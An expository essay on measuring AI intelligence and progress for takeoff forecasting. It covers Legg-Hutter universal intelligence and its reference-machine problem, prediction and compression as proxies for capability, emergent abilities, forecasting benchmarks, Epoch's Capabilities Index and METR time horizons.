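Switching reference machines raises the bound on the total loss of Solomonoff's predictor by at most the length of a translator between the machines. In Υ, however, that length appears in an exponent, so a 20-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) investigated how much the choice of weights can matter. In one of their examples, the agent's first action leads permanently either to "heaven", where the reward is always 1, or to "hell", where it is always 0. If this environment gets 99.9 percent of the weight, every agent that always makes the same first move scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, whatever it does later.

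They also consider AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent with the highest possible Υ. It combines Solomonoff's predictions with perfect planning, and no computer could run it. Suppose we choose any computable policy, such as doing nothing, and give a large weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows this policy but gives it the lowest possible reward forever if it deviates. An AIXI that starts with these weights as its prior will do nothing unless it expects very little reward from doing nothing. Because it never deviates, it never learns that it would not have been punished.

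As a result, the agent that scores highest under one machine can score close to the minimum under another. Leike and Hutter also prove that for any computable policy, including doing nothing, some choice of weights gives it almost the highest possible score. They conclude that AIXI is only a relative standard of intelligence.

A forecaster whose predictions don't affect what happens next is safer from a foolish prior, because she sees the next symbol whatever she predicts and can correct herself. This is an advantage of measuring prediction, but it doesn't solve the weighting problem. The guarantee limits the total loss of one ideal predictor, but two real predictors can still change order. For example, A overtakes B if a new machine raises the patterns' share of the weight from 50 to 70 percent.

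The obvious solution is a "natural" reference machine, but nobody has satisfactorily defined one. Markus Müller tried to derive one from how easily machines simulate each other, and found that the probability distribution he needed doesn't exist. We could require a short translation to some standard machine, but then we have to choose the standard. Even short translations don't rule out bad machines. If Leike and Hutter's threshold for "very badly" is a reward of about a thousandth, their do-nothing machine needs only 10 extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. The number of extra bits the standard machine needs to run the do-nothing machine's programs depends mainly on the length of the descriptions of the standard machine and the favoured policy.

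Legg and Hutter expect that switching between simple machines will make little difference for highly intelligent agents, and they may be right. No sensible examiner would choose the do-nothing machine, but that choice relies on the examiner already having an idea of what intelligence looks like, which the formula was supposed to provide.

### Can intelligence explode if it has a maximum?

Since no agent can score higher than AIXI, Υ has a ceiling. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Marcus Hutter considered whether this rules out an intelligence explosion. It would in a world containing only noughts and crosses, because the best strategy is easy to learn and after that a player can only become faster. Chess also has a best strategy, but no one can compute it in practice, so players can keep getting closer without reaching it.

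Suppose perfect chess counts as an intelligence of 1, and the best program at time *t* has an intelligence of *t*. The best program's score then reaches the maximum at time 1 without any explosion. If we measure intelligence as 1/(1 − *I*) instead, where *I* is the original score, the new score goes to infinity as *t* approaches 1. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible because an extra 0.001 seems like a tiny improvement anywhere on it. But that assumes the scale has equal units, which is the point in dispute.

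Hutter also argues that among agents close to AIXI, a tiny advantage in Υ might decide which of them survives or gains power, just as a fraction of a second can decide a race. He admits that the analogy is weak, but it shows that a small gain on a bounded scale could have very large effects. He doubts that people are already near the top of the scale but can't rule it out.

Hutter also distinguishes speed from intelligence. If a simulated world and all its inhabitants ran a thousand times faster, the inhabitants would notice nothing, while outsiders would see a thousand years of its history pass in one. Υ is measured over rounds of interaction, so the time an agent takes to think doesn't affect it. A takeoff in which laboratories ran the same AI system faster would therefore leave Υ unchanged, however much research the system did. A prediction score has the same limitation unless the test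 has a time limit.

### Tests that someone could run

A practical test needs a computable measure of complexity. A common choice is Leonid Levin's *Kt*. *The anYnt Project Intelligence Test* (Insa-Cabrera, Hernandez-Orallo and colleagues, 2012) defines it as a program's length plus the logarithm of its running time, using the program with the smallest total. With logarithms to base 2, a million steps add about 20 bits to the total. A search for the best program can therefore stop slow programs instead of running them indefinitely.

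José Hernández-Orallo used *Kt* in the C-test, a set of letter sequences like those in IQ tests. The sequence a, d, g, j continues with m and has a complexity of 9. The sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x alternates between two simpler sequences, continues with g and has a complexity of 12. Every item has one explanation that is much simpler than any alternative, which makes the answers less sensitive to the reference machine. Legg and Hutter knew of no other formal definition of intelligence that had led to a usable test.

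*Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) proposes an "anytime" test that also includes actions and is meant for people, animals and machines of any speed. The examiner can stop the test at any moment and get an approximate score, which is more accurate the longer the test has run. The test adapts to the examinee's level and gives complex environments more weight than Υ does.

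They also require environments to react immediately, give balanced scores, and distinguish between agents. The last requirement would matter for a pure prediction test too. A fair coin is one of the simplest possible sources, so weighting sources by simplicity gives it a large share, but every good predictor loses exactly one bit per toss on it. Each of these conditions makes the test more practical but also brings back a decision by the examiner, which a universal measure was meant to avoid.

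*Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) describes a narrower option, in which the environments are games that always end. A game's complexity depends on the length of its rules in a special language and on the computing needed to run it. One-player games give an absolute score. Two-player games give a ranking, which may contain more information but, like a chess rating, depends on who else is playing.

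A tester can also give all the weight to one source, such as text. Matt Mahoney proposed replacing the Turing test with text compression, since compressing dialogue well requires predicting which replies are likely. Legg and Hutter object that a young child knows a great deal about dealing with the world, but little of that knowledge would help to compress an encyclopedia.

### Difficulty as a unit

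Complexity is a poor guide to difficulty. Legg and Hutter describe an environment with a very rich structure that pays the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so it is complex but easy. The cipher stream is simple, because a short program with a 128-bit key generates it, but nobody can predict it. One recurrent problem with universal tests, according to *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013), is that they use a universal distribution in place of a real measure of difficulty.

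*Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018) defines a task's difficulty as the logarithm of the number of computational steps needed to find an acceptable way of doing it, including the steps spent trying and checking candidates. A task that takes about a million steps has a difficulty of 20 bits, and one that takes about a billion has a difficulty of 30 bits.

"Acceptable" requires a threshold. Hernández-Orallo's main example is a task in which an animal has to pick the panel with fewer dots, which researchers have tried with a dolphin and, in a similar form, a sea lion. Being right 99 percent of the time would be a different, harder task than being right 80 percent of the time. He warns that averaging results from different tasks may be meaningless if they are in different units, such as bits per character and bits per word. With thresholds, we can instead ask how difficult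 a task can be before the system fails.

This replaces many incompatible units with one. But a system that handles 30-bit mazes may fail at 30-bit translations, so we still have to decide how much each kind of task counts. The threshold also discards information, because a system that barely passes gets the same credit as one that makes no mistakes.

### Hibbard's prediction game

Hibbard's *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* uses no weights. It numbers sets of environments in order of difficulty, and an agent's score is the number of the hardest set it can pass. Easy environments can't dominate this score, because passing more of them doesn't raise it.

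In Hibbard's version for prediction, a predictor tries to guess the next binary digit while an opponent, the evader, tries to produce a digit the predictor won't guess. An evader with enough time can simulate the predictor and produce the opposite digit, but a predictor with enough time may be able to work out what the evader will do. The result depends heavily on how quickly their running times can grow from round to round. An evader allowed *n*² steps in round *n* has 10,000 steps in round 100, while one allowed 2ⁿ steps has about 10³⁰. Hibbard ranks evaders by this growth rate and scores predictors by the levels they can defeat, with an infinite score for a predictor that learns to predict every evader in the hierarchy.

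Alexander and Hibbard (2021), in *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate*, call Hibbard's way of numbering growth rates somewhat arbitrary, and separate it from the idea of measuring a predictor by the growth rates it can defeat. They consider several alternatives to this numbering. One uses the "big-O" classes of computer science, which ignore constant factors, so *n*² and 50*n*² count as the same rate. A predictor's score is then a class of growth rates instead of a number.

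Such a scale can rank predictors, but a takeoff model can't multiply a class of growth rates by 1.2. *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence* raises a similar doubt about Υ. In one version of that measure, a group of agents all score zero even though some outperform others in a certain sense. Ordinary numbers may therefore be too limited to measure intelligence. The paper suggests a non-Archimedean number system, in which one positive quantity can be larger than any finite multiple of another.

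Hibbard's game also has practical problems. A predictor only has to learn to beat an evader eventually, so one that takes a trillion rounds gets the same credit as one that takes ten. No laboratory can observe a growth rate in an endless game. A predictor could also be excellent at forecasting rain, which doesn't react to forecasts, without reaching a high level.

Gamez's algorithm is much closer to being usable on existing systems. It compares a system's predictions with what happens in its test environments, so it needs neither rewards nor an opponent. In his preliminary experiments, it could track the changing intelligence of a simulated agent in a maze. This shows that the measure meets the minimum requirement of responding to learning, but not how to compare an agent that has mastered mazes with one that has mastered text.

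### Skill that money can buy

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet objected to treating skill as intelligence. If developers know the task in advance, they can build in knowledge about it or train the system on as many examples as it needs. This can produce almost any level of skill without making the system better at learning anything else. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Roughly, a system scores higher under his formula the more the tasks it masters differ from what it has met before, and the less prior knowledge and experience it needed to master them.

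Adding up log loss from the first symbol of an unfamiliar source partly achieves this. Imagine a sequence with a hidden rule. One system loses one bit on each of the first 10 digits, then works out the rule and predicts every later digit with certainty. Another takes 100 digits to do the same. Both have zero loss if we test them only after the thousandth digit, but if we count from the start, the first has lost 10 bits and the second 100. The total loss therefore measures how much experience each system needed during the test.

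However, it doesn't adjust for what a system knew beforehand. If a designer raises a Bayesian forecaster's prior weight for the correct rule from 1/1,024 to one half, the forecaster's maximum total extra loss while learning the rule falls from ten bits to one, although it still learns by Bayes' theorem. A language model trained on much of the internet starts with a similar advantage.

The examiner can make this harder by writing the sources after the developers have finished. But if the developers know how she generates the sources, they can generate millions of similar ones and train on those. If they don't know, the result depends on which sources she considers fair, which is again a problem of choosing weights. Chollet's own measure has the same problem, because someone has to choose the range of tasks and how much each counts. His formal definitions also rely on the lengths of shortest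 programs, which nobody can compute.

A takeoff model may not need to measure efficiency. Legg and Hutter exclude the use of computing resources from their definition of intelligence, arguing that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. Similarly, if a laboratory can use data and computing power to train a system that is skilled at AI research, research will speed up whether or not Chollet would call the system intelligent. Learning efficiency matters most when there is nothing to train on, as in a research field that doesn't exist yet.

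### More than a spectator

In a sequence test, the system's actions don't affect the next symbol. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe point out that if an agent's actions affect its rewards but not its observations, their own test measures sequence prediction and ignores planning. This is Legg and Hutter's main criticism of the C-test. They write that success in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator".

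They illustrate planning with a playground slide. An agent at the bottom can rest for a small reward, or climb for no reward and slide down in the next round for a larger one. Over the first two rounds, resting earns 3/64, and climbing and then sliding earns 1/4. An agent could predict all of these rewards perfectly and still stay at the bottom forever if it considers only the next reward when choosing.

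An agent can also predict well because it has seen so little. As long as the AIXI agent that fears hell if it departs from its policy keeps following that policy, its predictions of the resulting rewards converge on the truth. It may therefore predict the results of its own behavior very well without learning anything about the alternatives. In a task that rewards correct guesses of binary digits, the wrong prior can even lead it to guess right only a third of the time, when random guessing would be right half the time.

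Scientists can get evidence faster by designing experiments, but a test with fixed inputs gives no credit for this skill. If one theory gives an event in nature a chance of 50 percent and another gives it 51 percent, it takes about 40,000 observations to tell them apart. If someone designs an experiment that succeeds 90 percent of the time under one theory and 10 percent under the other, three successes in a row multiply the odds in favor of the former by 729.

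If we let systems choose their own inputs and score them on whatever they see, they can score well by avoiding anything surprising. An agent that sits in a dead end of a maze and looks at the wall will soon have almost no loss. We could instead let each system gather a limited amount of evidence, then score it on questions the examiner fixed beforehand. Log loss would still reward honest probabilities, and a well-chosen experiment would now improve the score. But the examiner would still choose the questions, and much of the skill in research lies in finding a question worth asking.

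## Do better predictors do better at other things?

A prediction score is useful in a takeoff model only if it rises with the abilities that AI research needs. We can check part of this by giving the same systems a prediction task and other tests. Researchers have mostly done this with language models, because anyone with a model's weights can measure its log loss on a text and also ask it questions.

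### Compression and benchmark scores

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, compared 31 public language models of 1.3 to 72 billion parameters. They measured each model's log loss, in bits per character, on roughly 100 million characters each of web pages, code and mathematics papers. They used the newest text they could get, from 2023, so that the models were unlikely to have trained on it. They then tested the models on 12 benchmarks of general knowledge, coding and mathematics.

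The correlation between average loss and average benchmark score was −0.93, where −1 would mean that every model lay exactly on a falling straight line. A straight line fitted to the results predicted the average score to within about 3 percentage points, and rewording the questions can shift a model's score by that much. Within each of the three subjects, the correlation was about −0.95.

Huang and colleagues call the linear relationship a "universal principle", but their evidence is narrower. Twelve of the models specialized in code or mathematics and took only the tests in their own subject, so the overall figure of −0.93 can include at most 19 models, from nine families. In mathematics they also left out three Qwen models, which had probably seen benchmark questions during training. Excluding them was reasonable, but it also improved the fit, because they scored above the line.

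The text also has to match the test. Mathematics scores correlated much more weakly with the loss on web pages, as did general knowledge scores with the loss on code. Scores on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, had a correlation of −0.89 with the loss on web pages and −0.93 with the loss on textbooks. The choice of text therefore partly determines which ability the loss tracks.

The relationship between prediction and performance may also not be linear. In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested models that write code, and measured their loss on repositories created after the models' training data ended. Some models initially scored badly because they formatted their answers wrongly. StarCoder2-3B gave 136 empty answers on a single benchmark, but only one after a short round of training on formatting.

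With the formatting fixed, the logarithm of the benchmark score rose linearly as the loss fell, with a correlation of −0.956. The score itself therefore follows an exponential curve, on which equal savings in bits multiply the score by equal factors. If one saving raises the score from 20 to 30 percent, another of the same size raises it from 30 to 45. Xuyang and colleagues suggest that the earlier straight line was a short stretch of this curve.

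They report an error of 0.057 for the curve and 0.115 for a straight line. The first figure seems to be in logarithms of the score and the second in the score itself, so the comparison is less decisive than it looks. Neither shape can continue indefinitely, because the score cannot exceed 100 percent. On the curve in the example, two more equal savings would take the score from 45 percent to 67.5 and then to 101. The choice of shape still matters within the range they tested, because a steady fall in loss gives steady gains on the line and accelerating gains on the curve.

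### Training that comes after prediction

Huang and colleagues tested only base models, which have learned to predict text and little else. Before releasing a model, developers usually train it further, first on examples of good answers and then often by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and is rewarded for solving them. This training specializes the model in answering requests, so it is no longer a general predictor of text. It can get better at mathematics while getting worse at predicting web pages.

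These later gains can be large. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that further training raised the mathematics score of SmolLM3, a small open model, from 58.4 to 82.8 percent. Part of the gain may have come from practice, since the training data included the benchmark's training questions. Either way, the base model's loss on ordinary text is unchanged by the further training, so it can't reflect the 24-point gain.

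It might still predict which models will benefit most. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this using chess, where they could control everything the models saw. They trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the moves in human games, then trained them on chess puzzles with reinforcement learning, rewarding a model only when every move in its solution was correct.

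The loss on human games predicted how well the models later solved puzzles, although the moves people play are often not the best ones. The rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models, had a magnitude of 0.93 after a little reinforcement learning and 0.99 after ten thousand times as much. A curve again fitted better than a line. Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in mathematics, but they compared only 14 training stages of a single billion-parameter model.

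These correlations compare models that had the same amount of reinforcement learning. Two models with equal losses can perform very differently if one gets a hundred times more reinforcement learning. Models that had trained on more games also improved faster, so the starting loss didn't capture everything that affected later performance.

When a task allows several attempts, the model with the lower average loss can also solve fewer questions. For example, two models might answer 100 questions that each have one right answer. The first gives the right answer a probability of 25 percent on every question, so its average loss is 2 bits. The second gives it a probability of 100 percent on 90 questions and 1 in 1,024 on the other ten, so its average loss is 1 bit. With one attempt per question, the first model solves about 25 questions and the second about 90. With 16 attempts per question,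 and someone who can recognize a right answer, the first solves about 99 and the second still solves about 90.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coverage Principle* that loss sometimes fails to predict later success because it doesn't always track coverage, which is whether the model gives good answers at least a modest probability. Success over repeated attempts, and probably in reinforcement learning, depends on coverage. When they trained models on a puzzle about graphs, the excess loss kept falling while coverage sometimes got worse. They also prove that next-token training tends to improve coverage, so the two usually improve together. But loss and coverage are most likely to diverge in work that involves trying many ideas and checking them, as research often does.

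The failure is even clearer among models of the same size. For *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) made 50 versions of a billion-parameter model, varying the training data and what the model had to predict. They then trained every version on examples from the same tasks. The version with the lower perplexity did better in only 33 to 38 percent of the 1,225 pairs, depending on the task, which is worse than chance.

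Some of the versions had learned to fill in missing passages instead of continuing a text, so a test of continuing text put them at a disadvantage. Perplexity was informative only when Zeng and colleagues measured it on missing passages. The model with the lower perplexity was then the better one 61 to 70 percent of the time.

### Good predictors that can do little else

People are surprisingly bad at predicting the next token, the task on which developers train language models. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), by Buck Shlegeris and colleagues, describes two experiments with text from the web. In one, people guessed the next token. In the other, they judged the relative likelihood of two tokens, and the paper uses these judgments to estimate human perplexity. People did worse on both measures than GPT-2-large and GPT-Neo-1.3B, small models that had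 difficulty producing a coherent page of text.

If we fitted a line relating language models' prediction scores to their performance on other tasks, people's prediction scores would place them below GPT-2 on those tasks. One explanation, from *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024), is that the models store more general knowledge than any person. Knowing thousands of place names, for example, helps predict many tokens but helps with few decisions. The models had also practiced on billions of tokens, while the people tested were doing a task nobody does in daily life.

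The same paper shows how a model can predict nearly every token and still fail at planning. On a map with five paths leading out from a central point, the model has to write down the path to a given goal, one step at a time. Only the first step is difficult, because after that the model just follows the path it is on. A model that guesses the first step at random loses 2.3 bits there and nothing afterwards, which averages less than half a bit per step on a five-step path, but it takes the wrong path four times out of five. Models trained in the usual way learned this shortcut and chose paths no better than chance.

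The Hutter Prize has produced programs that predict text very well but can do almost nothing else. Marcus Hutter founded it in 2006 to reward progress in compressing a fixed extract from English Wikipedia, which has been one billion bytes long since 2020. The decompression program counts towards the total size, so entrants can't hide the text inside it. The rules also limit computing time and memory.

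A winning entry from 2024, by Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll, reduced the file to about 110.8 million bytes, or 0.89 bits per character. It combines the predictions of many small models that learn from the file as they go. In tests by Delétang and colleagues, DeepMind's Chinchilla compressed the same file to 8.3 percent of its size, compared with 11.1 percent for the winning entry. But Chinchilla's parameters take up about 140 times as much space as the file, so it would finish last under the prize's rules.

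The Large Text Compression Benchmark uses the same file with looser limits on computation. According to *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026), variants of two programs, CMIX and NNCP, hold its top two places. NNCP is a neural network that trains on the file while compressing it. Nobody uses these programs to answer questions or write software, and some of the work on them exploits peculiarities of this one file. The 2021 winner, for example, reordered the Wikipedia articles to put similar ones together, which shortens the compressed file but doesn't help predict other text.

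*Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) argues that even ordinary compression depends on detecting structure, in reply to the objection that a program can make a .zip file without understanding the text. It adds that the amount of compression doesn't show what the compressor has understood. A repeated phrase and a law of physics can save the same number of bits, but only the law is useful for a task like building a bridge.

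Scores on intelligence tests can mislead in the same way. *A Computer Program Capable of Passing I.Q. Tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes a program of about 960 lines that scored near the human average on several published tests, though well below it on others. The program recognized common types of question, such as number series, and applied simple rules to them. A person who can continue number series usually has many other abilities, and the program had none of them. The tests rely on this correlation between abilities, which holds for people but not necessarily for anything else that can answer the questions.

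*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) compared models' scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles designed for AI systems, with their results on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. Models that did better on the puzzles did not reliably do better in the votes.

### Smooth losses and sudden jumps

Other scores can seem to jump even if a loss falls smoothly. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. On some arithmetic tasks, for example, scores stayed close to zero over a wide range of model sizes and then rose sharply.

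Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from the scoring. Suppose a model has the same log loss on every digit of a sum with a ten-digit answer.

| Loss per digit (bits) | Chance of getting one digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 3% |
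| 0.25 | 84% | 18% |
| 0.125 | 92% | 42% |
| 0.0625 | 96% | 65% |

The first halving lowers the loss by half a bit per digit and raises the share of correct answers by only 3 percentage points, while the third lowers it by an eighth of a bit and adds 24 points. On a test with 20 questions, the first two models would probably both score zero or close to it, so the ability would seem to appear suddenly.

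Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under just two scoring methods. One requires an exact match, and the other gives credit only if the model ranks the right option first. When they instead counted the wrong digits in GPT-3's answers, its arithmetic improved smoothly with model size. They also made smooth progress in image models look sudden by choosing a strict enough score.

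Wei replied that an exact match is often what we care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and 37 is no use. This is compatible with the explanation for the jump, but it means the harsh score may be the relevant one. An engineer who needs a working program gains little from a model that gets each line nearly right, but a great deal once whole programs start to work.

A second reply is that some jumps remain under continuous scoring. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), compared models of several sizes at the same loss. On some benchmarks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a certain threshold, even with continuous scores. Huang and colleagues avoided the problem by testing only well-trained models that already had the relevant abilities, so we can't use their line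 to predict when an ability will first appear.

In 2024, Schaeffer and other colleagues described how a model taking a multiple-choice test can give the right answer more probability than before and still get the question wrong, because it has also raised the probability of a wrong option. If the right answer rises from 20 to 30 percent while a wrong one rises from 15 to 40, the log loss improves but the model's answer goes from right to wrong. To predict the benchmark score, we would also need to know how the probabilities of the wrong options change.

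### Forecasting real events

Forecasting real events probably uses skills closer to those needed for research than guessing the next token does. Systems also can't have memorized the answers if they make their forecasts before the events happen.

ForecastBench, which Ezra Karger and colleagues introduced in 2024, publishes new questions every two weeks. Some come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and software generates others from data such as share prices and economic statistics. Systems receive Brier scores, where lower is better and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. In the original tests, language models that did better on ForecastBench also tended to do better in human preference votes, with a correlation of about −0.7 between the Brier score and the votes.

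Because the questions keep changing, a system can get a good score by facing easy ones. The organizers correct for this with a statistical model that treats each score as a number for the forecaster plus a number for the question. Suppose the average Brier score is 0.10 on one set of questions and 0.20 on another. A system that scores 0.09 on the first set is 0.01 better than average, and one that scores 0.17 on the second is 0.03 better. Adjusted to questions with an average score of 0.15, their scores become 0.14 and 0.12, so the second system ranks higher.

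This adjustment assumes that an advantage of 0.03 means the same on easy and hard questions. That can't be exactly right, since nobody can beat an average of 0.02 by 0.03. The assumption matters especially for comparisons with people. The superforecasters in the original study answered their questions in 2024, and later models can't fairly answer the same ones because the outcomes may be in their training data. The comparison therefore depends on the questions' estimated difficulty.

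In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, reported an adjusted score of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best language model, GPT-4.5. On a straight-line extrapolation, the scores would be equal around November 2026, with a 95 percent interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Drawing a straight line in Brier points is another choice of scale, and the predicted date might change if progress slowed as models approached the ceiling.

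Metaculus, a forecasting website, adjusts for difficulty by comparing people on the same question. To compute a forecaster's peer score, it takes the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, subtracts the average of the other forecasters' logarithms, and multiplies the result by 100. If an event happens after she said 80 percent and everyone else said 60, she gets 29 points. If she said 95 and the others said 90, she gets only 5, because the question was easy for everyone.

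In the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus compared a team of the best bots with professional forecasters. The bots trailed by 20 points per question, which means they typically gave the actual outcome about 18 percent less probability than the professionals did. In the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to anyone, a system from the British company Mantic finished eighth among more than 500 entrants. An AI system won a seasonal cup for the first time in 2026.

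The win is good evidence that an AI system can compete with strong human forecasters over months of real questions, but weaker evidence that AI systems forecast better than superforecasters in general. A peer score depends on who else takes part, and the total in a cup depends on how many questions a forecaster answers and how early. An AI system can enter a forecast as soon as each question opens and revise it every day, which few people have time to do. It may therefore win partly by forecasting earlier and updating more often, even if its individual forecasts are no better than the best people's.

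Unlike our rain task, these contests also don't fix the inputs. Entrants can search the news and often see other forecasters' predictions, so a system that finds the right article or copies a good crowd forecast will score well. Finding the right article is a useful skill in a research assistant, but copying the crowd isn't much help on a question that nobody has studied.

### Is prediction like reaction time?

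Lewis likened prediction accuracy to reaction time, which goes with intelligence without being proportional to it. How well does the comparison hold up?

At first sight, prediction tracks test scores much more closely than reaction time does. In a study of 900 Scottish adults, Ian Deary, Geoff Der and Graeme Ford (2001) found a correlation of −0.31 between intelligence-test scores and the time people took to press a button at a signal, and −0.49 when they had to choose among four buttons. Huang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.93 between language models' prediction error and their benchmark scores.

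But correlations depend on how varied the subjects are. The largest models in Huang's comparison had dozens of times as many parameters as the smallest, and no two healthy adults differ nearly as much in brain size. If the models' losses had covered only a fifth of the range, with the same scatter around the line, the correlation would have weakened to about −0.45, close to the figure for the four buttons. Among Zeng's 50 models, which were all the same size, the correlation even had the opposite sign. Huang's stronger correlation may therefore be due as much to the choice of models as to prediction.

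The claim that prediction isn't proportional to ability is better supported. Even on Huang's straight line, a model that cuts its loss by 10 percent doesn't raise its score by 10 percent. Code scores and chess puzzle results followed curves, and benchmark scores have no agreed unit. Lewis also denies that better next-token prediction brings proportionally better geopolitical forecasts.

Both measures can also change without a corresponding change in ability. Lewis mentions memory athletes, who train themselves to repeat hundreds of digits when most people manage about seven, without becoming superintelligent. A company can use more computing power to roughly double the speed of an AI system's answers without changing the answers. Similarly, a developer can lower a model's loss by training it on the test text.

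The analogy is weaker in one respect, because developers produce language models by training them to predict, whereas nobody becomes intelligent by practicing pressing buttons. A lower loss on new text is therefore often a sign that the model has learned something useful in training. We therefore have reason to expect the correlation to continue among models trained in the same way, but we can't infer how much better a model will do at other tasks for each bit its loss falls.

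It gives us much less reason to expect one relationship for every kind of system. Lewis points out that a single scale of general ability works fairly well among people, because their brains are similar, and among language models, because they are also similar to one another. If people took the models' benchmarks, or models took people's intelligence tests, the scores would still be informative, but less so.

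A law connecting prediction to ability would have to hold regardless of how a system achieved its score, just as ten kilograms of sand stretch a spring as far as ten kilograms of books. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues came closest to such a law when they found that models of different sizes, trained on the same data, perform similarly once they reach the same loss. *Information Capacity* (2025) also uses compression, adjusted for the amount of computation used, to predict performance within a series of models. The relationship broke down when Zeng and colleagues changed what models of one size had to predict, and it fails completely if we include people or the Hutter Prize programs.

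This makes it harder to forecast a takeoff, in which AI systems would help change how developers build later systems. Shen and colleagues could predict puzzle scores from losses because every model went through the same kind of training. If a new system learns mainly from its own experiments, a line fitted to the text predictors of 2023 may predict its research ability no better than it predicts a human's.

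## Do capability indices and time horizons supply a better unit?

Log loss on text is a poor guide to systems that learn mainly in ways other than predicting text, so it may be better to test systems directly on difficult work. But each test covers only a short stretch of progress, so two groups have tried to build a scale that covers more. Epoch AI combines the results of dozens of benchmarks into one number. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long a task each system can complete.

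### Chaining benchmarks together

GPT and GPT-2, two early OpenAI models, would both score zero on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much better. The far more advanced o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. Neither test shows how much better o3 is than GPT-2, but a series of overlapping tests might.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, sets out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. It assumes that

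score = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty)),

where σ is the logistic curve, as in Rasch's model. Each model has one ability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. If the slope is 1, a model two units above the benchmark scores 88 percent and a model one unit below it scores 27 percent. On a benchmark with a slope of 2, a model needs to be only one unit above to score 88 percent, so the benchmark separates models more sharply but over a narrower range.

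Suppose model A scores 88 percent on an easy benchmark and 27 percent on a hard one, both with a slope of 1. Model A is then two units above the easy benchmark and one unit below the hard one, so the hard benchmark is three units harder. Model B takes only the easy benchmark, model C takes only the hard one, and each scores 50 percent. C must then be three units above B, although they took different benchmarks. We can check this by giving C the easy benchmark, where it should score 95 percent.

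Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Their program starts with every ability and difficulty at zero and every slope at 1. It then adjusts them all together to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones, with a small penalty for extreme values. The fit is fairly good, explaining an average of 81 percent of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

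The scores don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the predictions stay the same. The predictions also stay the same if we double every ability and difficulty and halve every slope. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an ability of 1.81 and GPT-5, at its high setting, had 2.65.

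Epoch's public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-5 scores 46 percent higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the first scale but 15 percent higher on the public index. The percentage depends on the choice of scale, as it does with Celsius and Fahrenheit, so only differences between scores could be meaningful.

The index now covers 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and uses a fitting method that also estimates uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the two fixed models have no uncertainty and every other model's range describes its position relative to them. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, scored 154 in November 2025, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4. Epoch estimated progress of about 15 points a year since April 2024, and at that rate the range covers more than five months of progress.

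Epoch put GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's figures, gives 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 and 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023. An earlier Epoch table listed GPT-4 at 125.8. Epoch refits the index when it adds models and benchmarks, so a model's score can change by a few points years after its last test.

### Measuring tasks in human hours

METR starts from a quantity that already has a unit. It gives people tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives AI systems the same tasks and fits the curve

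chance of success = σ(slope × (log horizon − log task length)).

This is Epoch's equation with the logarithm of human time as the task's difficulty and the logarithm of the model's time horizon as its ability. METR measures a task's difficulty by timing people, whereas Epoch has to infer each benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores. When a task's human time equals the model's horizon, the bracket is zero and the model has a 50 percent chance of success.

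The 80 percent horizon is the task length at which the same curve reaches 80 percent, or odds of four to one. Suppose a model has a 50 percent horizon of two hours, and its odds of success double each time the task length halves. Two halvings raise the odds from one to one to four to one, so its 80 percent horizon is 30 minutes. If another model has the same 50 percent horizon but needs two halvings to double its odds, it takes four halvings to reach four to one, and its 80 percent horizon is seven and a half minutes, a quarter of the first model's.

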